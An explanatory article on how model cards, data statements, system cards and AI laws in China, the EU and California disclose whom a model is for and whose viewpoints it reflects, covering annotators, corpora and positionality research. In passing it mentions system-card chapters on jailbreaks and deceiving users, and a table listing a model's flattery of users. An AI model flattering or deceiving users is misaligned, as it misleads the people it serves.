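# Disclosing whom an AI model is for and whose viewpoints it reflects

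## What model documentation is and how it came to cover people and viewpoints

Model documentation is what a developer publishes alongside an artificial intelligence model to explain it. The best-known kind is the model card, a short structured document that sets out a model's uses, tests and limits. Large developers now also publish system cards, which are longer and cover a model as released, including its safeguards. A behaviour specification sets out how a developer's model should behave. Researchers proposed the model card in 2018, when the typical model did one narrow job, such as labelling a photograph or scoring a comment. Today's models write prose and answer questions on any subject, including politics and religion, so developers also have reason to document whom they built a model for and whose views its answers reflect.

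### How a language model comes by its behaviour

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developer shapes its behaviour in stages, and the choices people make at each stage can introduce a viewpoint.

The first stage is the corpus, the body of text from which the model learns to predict. For Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company combined public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then removed duplicates and filtered the rest. Filtering determines whose writing stays in. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of C4, a large corpus of web text whose filter was meant to remove harmful content but also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. Other builders choose a standpoint on purpose, such as Te Hiku Media,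 which makes Māori language models from a corpus that the Māori community governs.

A model trained only on its corpus can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. To fine-tune it into one, the developer trains it on example answers, then has annotators (people paid to label data or rate answers) choose the better of two responses, and adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. On a contested subject, two annotators may well disagree about which response is better. Anthropic finds annotators through outside platforms. Its paragraph about them covers fair pay and workplace standards but not who they are or where they live. Anthropic also trains the model towards the values in Claude's constitution, the company's specification of how Claude should behave.

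The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. It can set the model's identity, values and tone. Companies mostly keep these prompts secret, and many instruct the model to conceal them, as Murray-Rust and colleagues note. A deployer, meaning an organisation that builds a product on a model, often writes the prompt for a model that another company made. The deployer also chooses which documents the product can search and how the interface presents the answers.

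Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a city should cap rents. The training corpus may contain more newspaper columns against rent caps than for them. The annotators may have preferred answers that list arguments on both sides. A tenants' union that deploys the model may instruct it to advocate for renters and give it access to the union's briefings. The answer reflects all of these, as well as how the user worded the question.

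According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI describes a similar division of labour, in which OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. So a document about the model alone covers only part of what shapes an answer, and the rest can matter a great deal. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a finding that contextual framing explains about 90% of the variance in models' answers to the political compass, a questionnaire that places respondents on a left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian one.

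### The model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They were worried about models that recognised faces, screened job applicants or informed police work. These models came with little or no documentation, and people found the faults only after the models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that these systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, which a buyer could not have predicted from the documentation.

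Mitchell and her co-authors, most of them at Google, took their idea from older industries such as electronics, where manufacturers publish datasheets showing how a component performs under different test conditions. They proposed a one- or two-page record for every released model, with test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, they cite a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against them because it hired both women and Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were male factory workers. Separate figures for women and for Black workers would not have shown that Black women were left out.

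The card has nine parts. The authors filled them in for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs:

| Part of the card | What the developer enters | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version and type | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018; a neural network for images |
| Intended use | Uses and primary intended users; uses to avoid | Fun and assistive applications, particularly for younger audiences; not for detecting emotion |
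| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Tested: age and gender. Relevant but untested: race, skin type, camera, lighting |
| Metrics | Measures of error, and the score that counts as a "yes" | Four error rates, with the cut-off at 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reason for choosing them | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs |
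| Training data | The same detail where possible, otherwise an outline | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and each combination | Error rates by age and gender |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, and steps against them | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Whatever remains open | No data on race or skin type; gender recorded only as male or not male |

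The breakdown showed that older men had a much higher false discovery rate than other groups, meaning that an unusually large share of those the classifier marked as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning that the classifier missed more of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an app that finds happy moments in a photo album, but might not suit a diverse group of users.

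Their second card covers a text classifier from Perspective API, which Jigsaw developed in 2017 to score how likely people are to find an online comment toxic. Crowd workers had labelled the training comments as toxic if they were "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make a person leave the discussion. Mitchell and colleagues tested the classifier on artificial sentences in which only the identity term changed, and measured for each term how well the scores separated toxic sentences from harmless ones. Version 1 did badly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Version 5 performed much more evenly across terms, and the researchers concluded that every new release needs a new card.

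The people who proposed the format wrote both cards as demonstrations. The cards show that a developer can write one and that the breakdown can expose faults an average would hide. They don't show whether reading a card changes which model people choose, which the proposers left to later research. The proposers also conceded that a card's reliability depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in, and they recommended outside audits as well.

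The format has a further gap for viewpoints, because it centers on error rates, which require a right answer. A photograph in the test set can be labelled "smiling" or "not smiling", but nobody can supply such a label for the rent question. Murray-Rust and colleagues make this point about "bias" in general. They argue that the word means deviation from a standard, and that most of what a language model writes has no standard to compare it with. They would ask instead about a model's positionality, the social, cultural and political position its output reflects. Even the toxicity labels depend on somebody's sense of what is rude. Mitchell and colleagues saw that such details mattered, but left the question of who did the labelling to the separate document that describes the data.

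### Data statements

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) had proposed a document of that kind, the data statement, which describes whose words are in a language dataset and who labelled them. Researchers in the field were careless about both. Two surveys cited in the paper found that between 33% and 81% of papers did not even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

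The omission has practical effects. Bender and Friedman recount a case in which a program that judged the sentiment of reviews rated Mexican restaurants lower than others with similar star ratings, because the word "Mexican" often appeared near negative words in the general web text the program was built on. Anyone who knew where the text came from could work out the cause.

A full data statement has entries for the reasons for choosing the texts, the language variety, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, and the genre and topic. Two other entries describe people. One gives the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of the speakers or writers. The other gives nearly the same details for the annotators and whoever wrote their instructions, on the grounds that a person's social position influences how they perceive what they are labelling. Papers that only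 use the dataset can include a summary of 60 to 100 words instead. The current template, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024), keeps both entries about people and has others for limitations and maintenance.

Bender and Friedman's worked example comes close to disclosing a viewpoint. It describes about 19,000 tweets that researchers had labelled for hate speech to find out whether expert annotators and crowd workers would produce different classifiers. The 16 experts were 13 women and 3 men aged 20 to 40, mostly white Europeans and native speakers of Danish, and the researchers had recruited them for their understanding of intersectional feminism. These details show readers whose idea of hate speech the expert labels reflect. The statement gives only the country of residence for the 1,065 crowd workers. Bender and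 Friedman consider even an admitted gap useful because it shows readers what is unknown. Like the model card's inventors, they showed that people can write the document and acknowledged that its effects would emerge only in practice.

### Datasheets, system cards and behaviour specifications

Datasheets also describe data, but they can cover any kind. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions about why and how someone created a dataset, what is in it, what it is for, and who maintains it. Gebru was also one of the model-card paper's nine authors, and Hugging Face's *The Landscape of ML Documentation Tools* names datasheets and data statements as the inspiration for model cards.

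The system card came later. Hugging Face traces it to a 2022 proposal for documenting several models and other software that work together, which used Meta's ranking of the Instagram feed as its example. Developers of large language models now use the name for their main release document, which has grown longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages, of which about two concern political bias and even-handedness. The earlier card for Claude Fable 5 had 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Much of the text in these cards covers testing for danger and misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for instance, has chapters on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), invented facts, mental health and deception of users.

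Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. They also found that the documents vary so much in coverage that readers struggle to compare them. Some developers have gone back to short summaries as a supplement. Anthropic (2026), for example, condenses its long cards into tables on its Transparency Hub web page.

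The intended readers have changed too. Mitchell and colleagues wanted their one- or two-page model cards to serve policymakers and also people affected by a model's output, who might look there for grounds to seek a remedy whether or not they used the model. Google's *Model Cards* now describes the format as a technical document for developers and other technical readers, though one that regulators and end users may still find useful.

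Unlike cards and datasheets, which describe something that exists, a behaviour specification sets out what the developer is aiming for, and the model may fall short of it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls the company's Model Spec a "public description of how we want our models to behave" and reorganises it around five values, including honesty and human agency. The contents and length of such a document follow no fixed template. It is a natural place for a developer to declare what stance a model should take on disputed questions, but whether the model takes that stance has to be tested, and the results belong in the system card.

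### Two separate disclosures

These documents can therefore carry two kinds of statement about people. The first names the intended audience, the people a developer says it built a model for. The second is a viewpoint disclosure, a published statement of the stance a model should take, the stance its answers actually show, or the source of either. A developer can publish one without the other, though the two are easy to confuse because a model built for one community may well share that community's outlook.

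Each of the two worked examples about offensive speech leaves out information of a kind that the other provides. According to the toxicity card, the classifier is meant to support human moderators and give feedback to people who write comments. The card lists "topic-neutrality" among the values that guide the Perspective team, but it does not identify the crowd workers whose sense of rudeness the classifier learned. The data statement for the hate-speech tweets describes the expert annotators, including their feminism and native languages, but its entry for "intended audience" refers to the people the tweets' authors were writing for. A company could train a classifier on those labels and publish the full description of the annotators without disclosing whether it built the tool for a newspaper's moderators or for a police force.

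## Stating whom a model is for

A developer that describes its comment filter as a tool for newspaper moderators has said who will operate it, but hasn't mentioned the readers whose comments the moderators may delete, the people whose comments the developer used for testing, or the people whose sense of rudeness the filter learned. The word "for" can refer to several of these groups, and a document that doesn't distinguish them is likely to mislead somebody. The table separates five groups, using this filter as an example.

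| Group | Who belongs to it | Example: a comment filter that a newspaper buys |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | People the developer had in mind as operators | The newspaper's moderators |
| Permitted users | Anyone whom the licence, terms of use or age limits allow | Any paying customer, including a police force if the terms don't exclude it |
| Affected people | People on whom the output has consequences, whether or not they use the model | Readers who post comments, and people whom the comments insult |
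| Tested population | People whose words, faces or requests the tests cover | The authors of the test comments |
| Raters | People whose preferences the developer trained the model to satisfy | The crowd workers who labelled comments as rude or acceptable |

The intended audience consists of the intended users, and the other groups may or may not overlap with it. A developer decides who its intended and permitted users are when it writes its product description and contracts. It can only predict who will be affected, because that depends on what users do with the model. The tested population and the raters are on record, and a developer that doesn't know who they were could have asked whoever recruited them.

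### The entries in a model card

The "intended use" section of a model card has entries for primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses. Developers can describe the uses as broadly or narrowly as they like. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a plant recogniser, which might be built for the whole world or only for the Pacific Northwest. Their suggestions for the entry on users are just as loose, and a developer might say the model was made for entertainment, for hobbyists or for businesses. They include users because this helps readers judge how well the model will handle different kinds of input.

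The entry for out-of-scope uses was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. It covers technology that people might confuse with the model, and related settings where they might try the model anyway. For instance, the card for the Perspective toxicity classifier rules out fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. Both exclusions protect people who write comments, who can also be users because the classifier is meant to give them feedback too.

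The card has places for most of the other groups, but in different sections, so a reader who looks only at "primary intended users" learns about just one of the five groups. The licence, which helps determine the permitted users, belongs under "model details". People the model might harm belong under "ethical considerations", and the tested population belongs under "factors" and "evaluation data". Details of the raters belong in the dataset's separate documentation.

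The smile detector's card shows how easily a model's intended users can differ from the people whose faces it is tested and used on. The developers had younger audiences in mind but tested the model on celebrities, whom annotators had sorted into young and old by appearance, so the results don't separate children from young adults. Even a test on children's faces might not have been enough, because the person using an app is often not the person in the picture. A teenager might run it on photographs of her grandfather, and the model did badly on older men. The card also suggests using the model to describe photographs to blind people, and those photographs could show anyone.

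Whom a model serves also affects which errors its developer tries hardest to avoid. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a surveillance system, whose operators may care most about not missing anyone, while the people being watched may care most about avoiding false alarms. The researchers recommend that developers publish every error rate and explain which ones they prioritised. Readers would learn more about whose interests came first from that explanation than from the entry for intended users.

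Whether a language model's output does harm can also depend on the audience. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes a shared catalogue of the ways generated text can hurt people. Each card lists a type of harm and who would suffer it, who might be readers, publishers of the text, or outsiders the text describes. A false statement may be dangerous for someone who wants political information but harmless for a novelist.

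Derczynski and colleagues also point out that communities set their own standards. Members of Wall Street Bets, an investing forum on Reddit, are content to describe themselves in ableist terms. Outside raters might well label the same posts as toxic. A filter trained on the raters' labels would satisfy them but annoy its intended users, the forum's members, even if the developer had described both groups accurately.

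### Three hard cases

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and writes a short summary of each. "Built for recruiters" accurately describes its intended users but leaves out the applicants, whom its output affects. Derczynski and colleagues consider outsiders in this position particularly vulnerable, because they have no say in the process and may never learn that anyone generated text about them. Recruiters may be happy with a quick, plausible shortlist even if the software underrates people with foreign degrees, so the company can find out whether it does only by testing it on such applicants. A useful statement would therefore name the recruiters as users and the applicants as affected people, and describe the applicants in the test data.

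A company might restrict its own chatbot to adults but sell access to the underlying model, which a second firm uses to build a homework app for twelve-year-olds. The children are intended users of the app but not of the model. The developer's contract with the app's maker determines whether they are permitted to use the model, and their parents will probably never see that contract. Describing the model as "for adults" would accurately state the developer's intention, but it would mislead a school that took it to describe who receives the model's answers.

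Neither company can correct this alone. The developer can state whether it lets its customers serve children, on what conditions, and whether it has tested the model for children. The app's maker can state which ages the app is meant for. For a model intended for a workplace with a very uniform staff, Mitchell and colleagues suggest one test set that matches the staff and another that includes children, elderly people and other outsiders, because the second may expose faults that routine testing misses. By the same reasoning, the developer of an adults-only model has grounds to test it for children, and can publish the results without inviting children to use the model.

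The last case is a chatbot that its maker describes as for everyone, with support for eighty languages, though nearly all of its tests were in English. "Support" may mean only that the chatbot accepts questions and replies in Swahili, for example, not that it is as accurate or refuses dangerous requests as reliably as in English. Derczynski and colleagues warn that harmful language takes different forms in different languages, and that tools for detecting it work best in the few languages with plenty of data. The maker therefore can't assume that its English results apply to the other languages.

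The same problem can go unnoticed within a single language. Some filters marked every message containing the word "toot" as profane, and people noticed only when they applied the filters to Mastodon, a social network whose users called their posts toots. So "tested in English" is still a coarse description of a population. But a Swahili speaker can act on it, whereas she could never disprove the company's claim that it had meant the chatbot for her too.

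### China's duty to name user groups

China's rules on such statements come closer than the European and Californian ones to requiring developers to name an audience. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have applied since August 15, 2023 to services for the public in mainland China. Article 10 requires providers to "clarify and disclose the user groups, occasions, and uses of their services". Some English translations have "target users" instead of "user groups", which would more clearly mean the intended users. The article requires the statement to be public but prescribes no format or level of detail, so it doesn't rule out an answer as broad as "the general public".

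The measures define users as organisations and individuals who use a service to generate content. This definition leaves out the job applicants, who generate nothing. It is also ambiguous for the homework app. A company that offers a model through a programming interface counts as a provider, and so does a firm that builds a public service on it. The app's maker would have to name schoolchildren, but the model's developer could argue that its users are the businesses that buy access, since organisations count as users.

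Article 10 also requires providers to "employ effective measures to prevent minor users from overreliance or addiction". It makes no exception for providers that have named only adults as their user group. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published draft measures on human-like AI interaction services, and took comments until January 25, 2026. The draft covers products that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally, and it cites China's regulations on protecting minors online among its legal bases.

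### The EU's duty to state a purpose

The EU's AI Act is mainly concerned with uses, and many of its duties depend on a system's "intended purpose". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the definition as the use that the provider has in mind for a system, along with the circumstances in which people are to use it. A provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. Everything the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation counts. A company that wrote "for adults" in its documentation and advertised to schools would have given two accounts of the system's purpose.

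The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Children's use of an adults-only product could fit this definition. It would fit less well if the developer's contract allowed customers to build apps for children, because then the developer would have accepted that use.

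High-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, must come with instructions. Under *Article 13* in the European Commission's online text, these must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy to expect, and known or foreseeable circumstances in which use or misuse could endanger people's health, safety or rights. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for particular "groups of persons on which the system is intended to be used". The word "on" matters here because recruiters use their software on applicants. According to a recital of the Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the instructions should also explain "intended and precluded uses", much like the model card's entry for out-of-scope uses.

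These instructions go to the deployer, not to the applicants. In the Act, a deployer is an organisation or person using a system professionally, such as the employer, and doesn't have to be building a product on a model. Some deployers must also write an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. A summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, which was written before the 2026 amendment, lists the "affected audience" among the things this assessment must describe. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance, so an ordinary private employer might not have to write one.

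None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Parliament and the Council postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery.

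Separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later. *Article 53* of the Act requires providers of these models to write documentation for authorities, who can request it, and for companies that want to build the model into their own systems, which receive it without an official request. The *Model Documentation Form*, which accompanies the EU's code of practice for these models, marks each item for one or both of these groups. The public is entitled only to a summary of the training content. Providers of openly released models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

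The Act's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that a developer must give companies that build on its model. The list includes "the tasks that the model is intended to perform", the kinds of system that can incorporate it, and the acceptable-use policies, but it has no entry for users. The maker of the homework app would therefore learn whether the policies allow apps for children, but the developer wouldn't have to say whom it built the model for.

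A general-purpose chatbot also raises the question of who sets its purpose. Suppose an employer asks ChatGPT, rather than recruitment software, to rank job applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user defines the purpose by choosing the specific use, and may then take on a provider's obligations. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of purpose, which refers to the use that the provider specifies. The Digital Omnibus also describes the provider as determining the purpose, though in a passage about safety components.

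The European Commission put its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) out for consultation, and their general principles address intended purpose. According to another law firm, Gowling WLG, the draft requires providers to state a purpose consistently across all their materials and to describe the uses of a multi-purpose system. Under that approach, a chatbot's maker couldn't leave it to customers to state the purpose, whereas under DLA Piper's, the employer could become responsible for documenting a system whose testing it knows little about.

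### California's transparency reports

California's law is the simplest of the three. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases the model. The report must state the model's "intended uses", the "languages supported" and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". A developer can include this information in a system card or model card. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning, so it does not cover highly capable models trained with less computation.

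California's list, like the EU's list for general-purpose models, has no entry for users. Restrictions on use can show who the permitted users are, for example if the terms exclude children. The entry for languages is weak evidence of whom a model is for, because a developer can list a language as supported without saying whether it tested the model in that language. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework, but this ban doesn't cover misleading accounts of a model's intended uses.

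The next table shows how far each statement covers the groups other than raters.

| Duty | Who receives the statement | Intended users | Permitted users | Affected people | Tested population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Article 10 | The public | Named directly | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| EU, instructions for high-risk systems | Organisations using the system | Only as part of the purpose | Only as part of the purpose | Performance for particular groups, when appropriate | Accuracy in tests; details of test data, when appropriate |
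| EU, documentation of general-purpose models | Companies building on the model; authorities on request | Only through intended tasks | Acceptable-use policies | No entry | For companies: type and origin of test data, where applicable |
| California, transparency reports | The public | Only through intended uses | Restrictions and conditions on use | Only through large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk | No entry; supported languages needn't be tested ones |

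No duty in the table explicitly requires a developer to say who the raters were. The EU's list for general-purpose models includes the type and provenance of training data, which might prompt a developer to mention the raters. Chinese law regulates raters' work in more detail. Providers must write clear rules for data labelers, train them and check samples of their labels, and inspectors can require providers to explain the rules. Officials can thus find out what the raters had to do, though the measures don't require officials to learn the raters' ages, nationalities or opinions. The public learns neither the rules nor these details about the raters.

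### Why a general-purpose developer may be unable to name its audience

A developer of a general-purpose model can object that it doesn't know who the model's audience will be. *Recital 101* of the EU's AI Act explains that developers must document such models partly because many systems, often made by other companies, may be built on them. Derczynski and colleagues describe a typical chain in which one company releases a model, another developer adapts it and uploads the result to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and a third firm puts it into an app or a customer service desk. The original developer may never hear of the third firm or its customers. If it tried to list everyone who might use the model, it would end up writing "everyone", which is how the uninformative statements arise.

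The developer may also have a legal motive for vagueness. In the EU, whether a system counts as high-risk depends heavily on its intended purpose. A company that named recruiters among its intended users would strengthen the case that it had built a recruitment tool and must meet the duties for high-risk systems. Calling the product "a general assistant for a wide range of tasks" carries less legal risk, though the description may also be sincere.

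The objection holds for intended users but not for the tested population. A model's developer knows which languages its tests used, and it can find out who wrote the test questions and who judged the answers. It could state, for example, that it had tested the model on requests from adults in four countries, in English, Spanish and Hindi, and had not tested it for children. A firm planning a homework app would then know that it needed to do its own testing. The statement wouldn't commit the developer to an audience, and it would remain true whatever other companies later did with the model.

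Derczynski and colleagues also reply that "usually, models are not used for *everything*". In their procedure for assessing a model, assessors first ask who the likely user is, what that person expects and will type in, and how public the output will be. They go through the entire catalogue of risks only if they have no particular use or audience in mind. A developer that runs its own chatbot can answer these questions for the chatbot, even if it can't answer them for every product that other firms build on the same model.

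A list of tested groups has weaknesses too. A developer may have tested a model on teenagers' requests because it expected trouble, so listing teenagers doesn't mean that the model suits them, and readers also need the results. The tests may also represent a group poorly. For example, questions translated from English into Hindi may not be what Hindi speakers would ask. Derczynski and colleagues recommend that people from a group help judge what a model writes about that group, and that assessors describe their own backgrounds. They also see a conflict of interest whenever a company assesses its own model, one that standard procedures and openness can reduce but not remove.

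## What it means for a model to represent a viewpoint

A reader who disagrees with a newspaper column on migration can look up who wrote it, what else the columnist has written and who owns the paper, but can't do this with a chatbot's answer on the same subject. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, observes that a chatbot "owns no property, supports no family, holds no office", and loses nothing whichever policy a government adopts. It has never migrated or competed with a migrant for a job. Yet its answers are fluent and often use the word "I", and people tend to read them as somebody's views. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe this as treating the model as if it were speaking, and argue that people often give such text more credit than it deserves.

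The claim that a model represents a viewpoint is about patterns in its answers and the people who shaped those answers. It can be true even if the model has never lived a life and doesn't believe anything.

### Positionality and bias

The idea of positionality, the position from which someone judges and speaks, comes from feminist theory. *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity* (Cambo and Gergle, 2022) traces it to a 1988 essay by Donna Haraway, who criticised scientists for presenting knowledge as though nobody in particular had produced it, which she called "the god trick". In her view, researchers who acknowledge their position can be more objective than those who claim to be neutral, because others can then take the conditions of the observation into account. For this reason, some researchers now publish a positionality statement with their work.

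Anyone who alleges bias needs a standard to measure it against. For an answer about migration, that standard could be equal space for each political party, space in proportion to each party's votes, majority opinion, economists' findings or refugees' legal rights. These standards would produce different answers, and choosing one means taking a side on what fairness requires. Researchers often leave their choice unstated. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of bias.

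A project page from the MIT Media Lab illustrates the difference with a tomato. Botanists class it as a fruit, nutritionists and American judges class it as a vegetable, and in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it is listed under miscellaneous. A classifier that learned from botanists would class tomatoes as fruit, which would be a position rather than an error.

"Bias" is still the better word where a standard exists. If a chatbot reports twice the true number of asylum applications, it is wrong from any position, and its developer can't excuse the mistake by saying that every model has a point of view. Neuman adds that a model may look politically biased merely because it rejects a falsehood. Many answers on contested subjects involve both accuracy and viewpoint, because the figures can be right or wrong, while the choice of which figures to include and whether to say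 "illegal" or "undocumented" reflects a position.

### Creators, intentions and answers

Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse: the position of a model's creators, the viewpoint they intend it to have, and the viewpoint its answers reflect. A team of atheists might intend a model to treat religious questions neutrally but produce one whose answers rest on secular assumptions. The researchers look for all three at each layer of a finished product, because different people make the decisions for each. The table gives a simplified version of their scheme.

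| Layer | Creators' position | Intended viewpoint | Enacted viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Whoever chose the sources and filters | Rules for including and excluding text | Leanings of a model before any fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning | Annotators, and the staff who instruct them | Behaviour specification; goals behind the preference data | How the model trades one value against another; flattery of users |
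| System prompt | Product teams and deployers | Identity, values and tone in the prompt | Answers that follow the prompt or depart from it |
| Product | Interface designers; whoever picks the searchable documents | Choice of sources and presentation | How confident and objective the answer appears |
| Conversation | The user, with a purpose and earlier messages | Any stance the user requests | The stance that emerges, which may drift |

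There is data on migration for the first two layers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied three models with public training data: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used other language models to classify samples of the training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and to detect each document's stance on eight policy issues. The corpora contained between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, although only about 5% of documents leaned either way. Differences in how the builders filtered their corpora seemed to have little effect on the direction of the lean.

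Among documents that took a stance on migration, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six datasets that the researchers examined. The lean was significantly stronger in the example answers for fine-tuning Olmo 3, where the ratio was more than six to one, than in the corpora. Olmo 3's answers opposed a restrictive migration policy both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not create the stance.

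Across the eight issues, the stances in the data and in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is a strong correlation, but it covers few issues, and Ceron and colleagues did not retrain a model on altered data to see whether its answers changed. Pythia's answers, unlike the other models', slightly favoured restricting migration, even though its corpus leaned the same way as theirs. However, Pythia gave so many invalid answers that its results are less reliable. Developers of the leading commercial models keep their corpora private, so outsiders can't repeat the study on those models.

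The other layers depend on the product. Suppose a public broadcaster uses such a model in an election guide. Its editors write a system prompt instructing the model to describe each party's migration policy and recommend none, so the intended viewpoint is neutrality between parties. The product team lets the guide search the manifestos of parties with seats in parliament. This leaves out a new party that campaigns mainly on migration, and voters who see a single, confidently worded summary may not notice. A voter types, "How do we stop the flood of migrants?" The answer might repeat the word "flood", replace it without comment or object to it, and whichever it does would be part of the enacted viewpoint. If the answer starts to argue against restrictions, a leaning from the corpus or fine-tuning may be showing despite the editors' instructions. Murray-Rust and colleagues call this a rupture.

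The same researchers considered who publishes statements about each of these. They found statements of intent at every layer, which tend to declare neutrality. Statements about the creators mostly concern people with little power, such as annotators and users, while companies describe themselves through general corporate values. Accounts of how models behave come mainly from outside auditors and researchers. This is an interpretation of the literature, not a count, and the researchers' table lists exceptions, including vendors' evaluations of their own models for political bias. Still, a company's declaration of neutrality is evidence only of the viewpoint it intended the model to have.

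### Annotators as a source of viewpoint

Developers train models on annotators' choices because people can readily say which of two answers they prefer, even when nobody can easily write a rule for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives this as the main appeal of the method, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method also makes the annotators' judgments part of the model.

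*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives an early account of whose judgments shaped a model, OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so the data rarely showed where others would have disagreed. The researchers also counted themselves as an influence, because they wrote the contractors' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. They included OpenAI's customers too, because customers' requests became training prompts, and the waiting list for customers had started with OpenAI's own employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right one to ask.

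Training a model towards written principles, such as Claude's constitution, moves some of the influence from annotators to the people who write the principles.

Knowing where annotators live doesn't reveal how they judge. Cambo and Gergle developed a method for finding out whose labels a classifier's predictions match. They define model positionality as a model's social and cultural position in relation to the people involved with it, including those who build it, label its data and use it. Their case study used nearly 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which Jigsaw had used for its Perspective toxicity classifier. Ten crowd workers had rated each comment on a scale from very toxic to very healthy, and often disagreed.

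Many workers had rated few of the same comments, so the researchers couldn't compare their ratings directly. They used software to find 13 recurring topics in the comments. For each worker, they recorded how much each topic featured in the comments the worker had rated very toxic, in those rated neutral, and so on. They call this table an annotator fingerprint. Two workers with similar fingerprints gave similar ratings to similar material. A classifier also rates comments, so the researchers could make a fingerprint for it and see which workers it resembled.

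The fingerprints fell into two main clusters, of 1,730 and 900 workers. In one comment, a Wikipedia editor told another to shut up and called them racist for judging acupuncture by Western standards. The larger cluster rated the comment very toxic, while the smaller one rated it a healthy contribution. Cambo and Gergle suspect that the larger cluster put civility first and the smaller one cared more about getting the article right, but can't be certain. When they grouped the workers by demographic traits instead, the groups were barely distinct.

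Cambo and Gergle then trained simple classifiers on the ratings. A classifier trained on one cluster's ratings tended to resemble that cluster. One trained on everyone's ratings could end up closer to either cluster, depending on a setting that controls how closely it fits its training examples. A developer would normally pick the version that best predicts the most common rating, and those versions landed in an area of the two-dimensional map with very few workers. The majority label may thus express a judgment that hardly anyone shares. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because the map simplifies much more complicated data.

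*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared the judgments of several classifiers and GPT-4, a leading model at the time, with those of people who had not labelled the training data. The 1,096 volunteers, from 87 countries, judged short texts from a pool of 600. Half the texts described everyday actions that might or might not be acceptable, and half were possible hate speech. The models' judgments were mostly closest to the average judgments of white, college-educated and younger people and of people from English-speaking countries. They agreed less with those of non-binary people and non-native English speakers.

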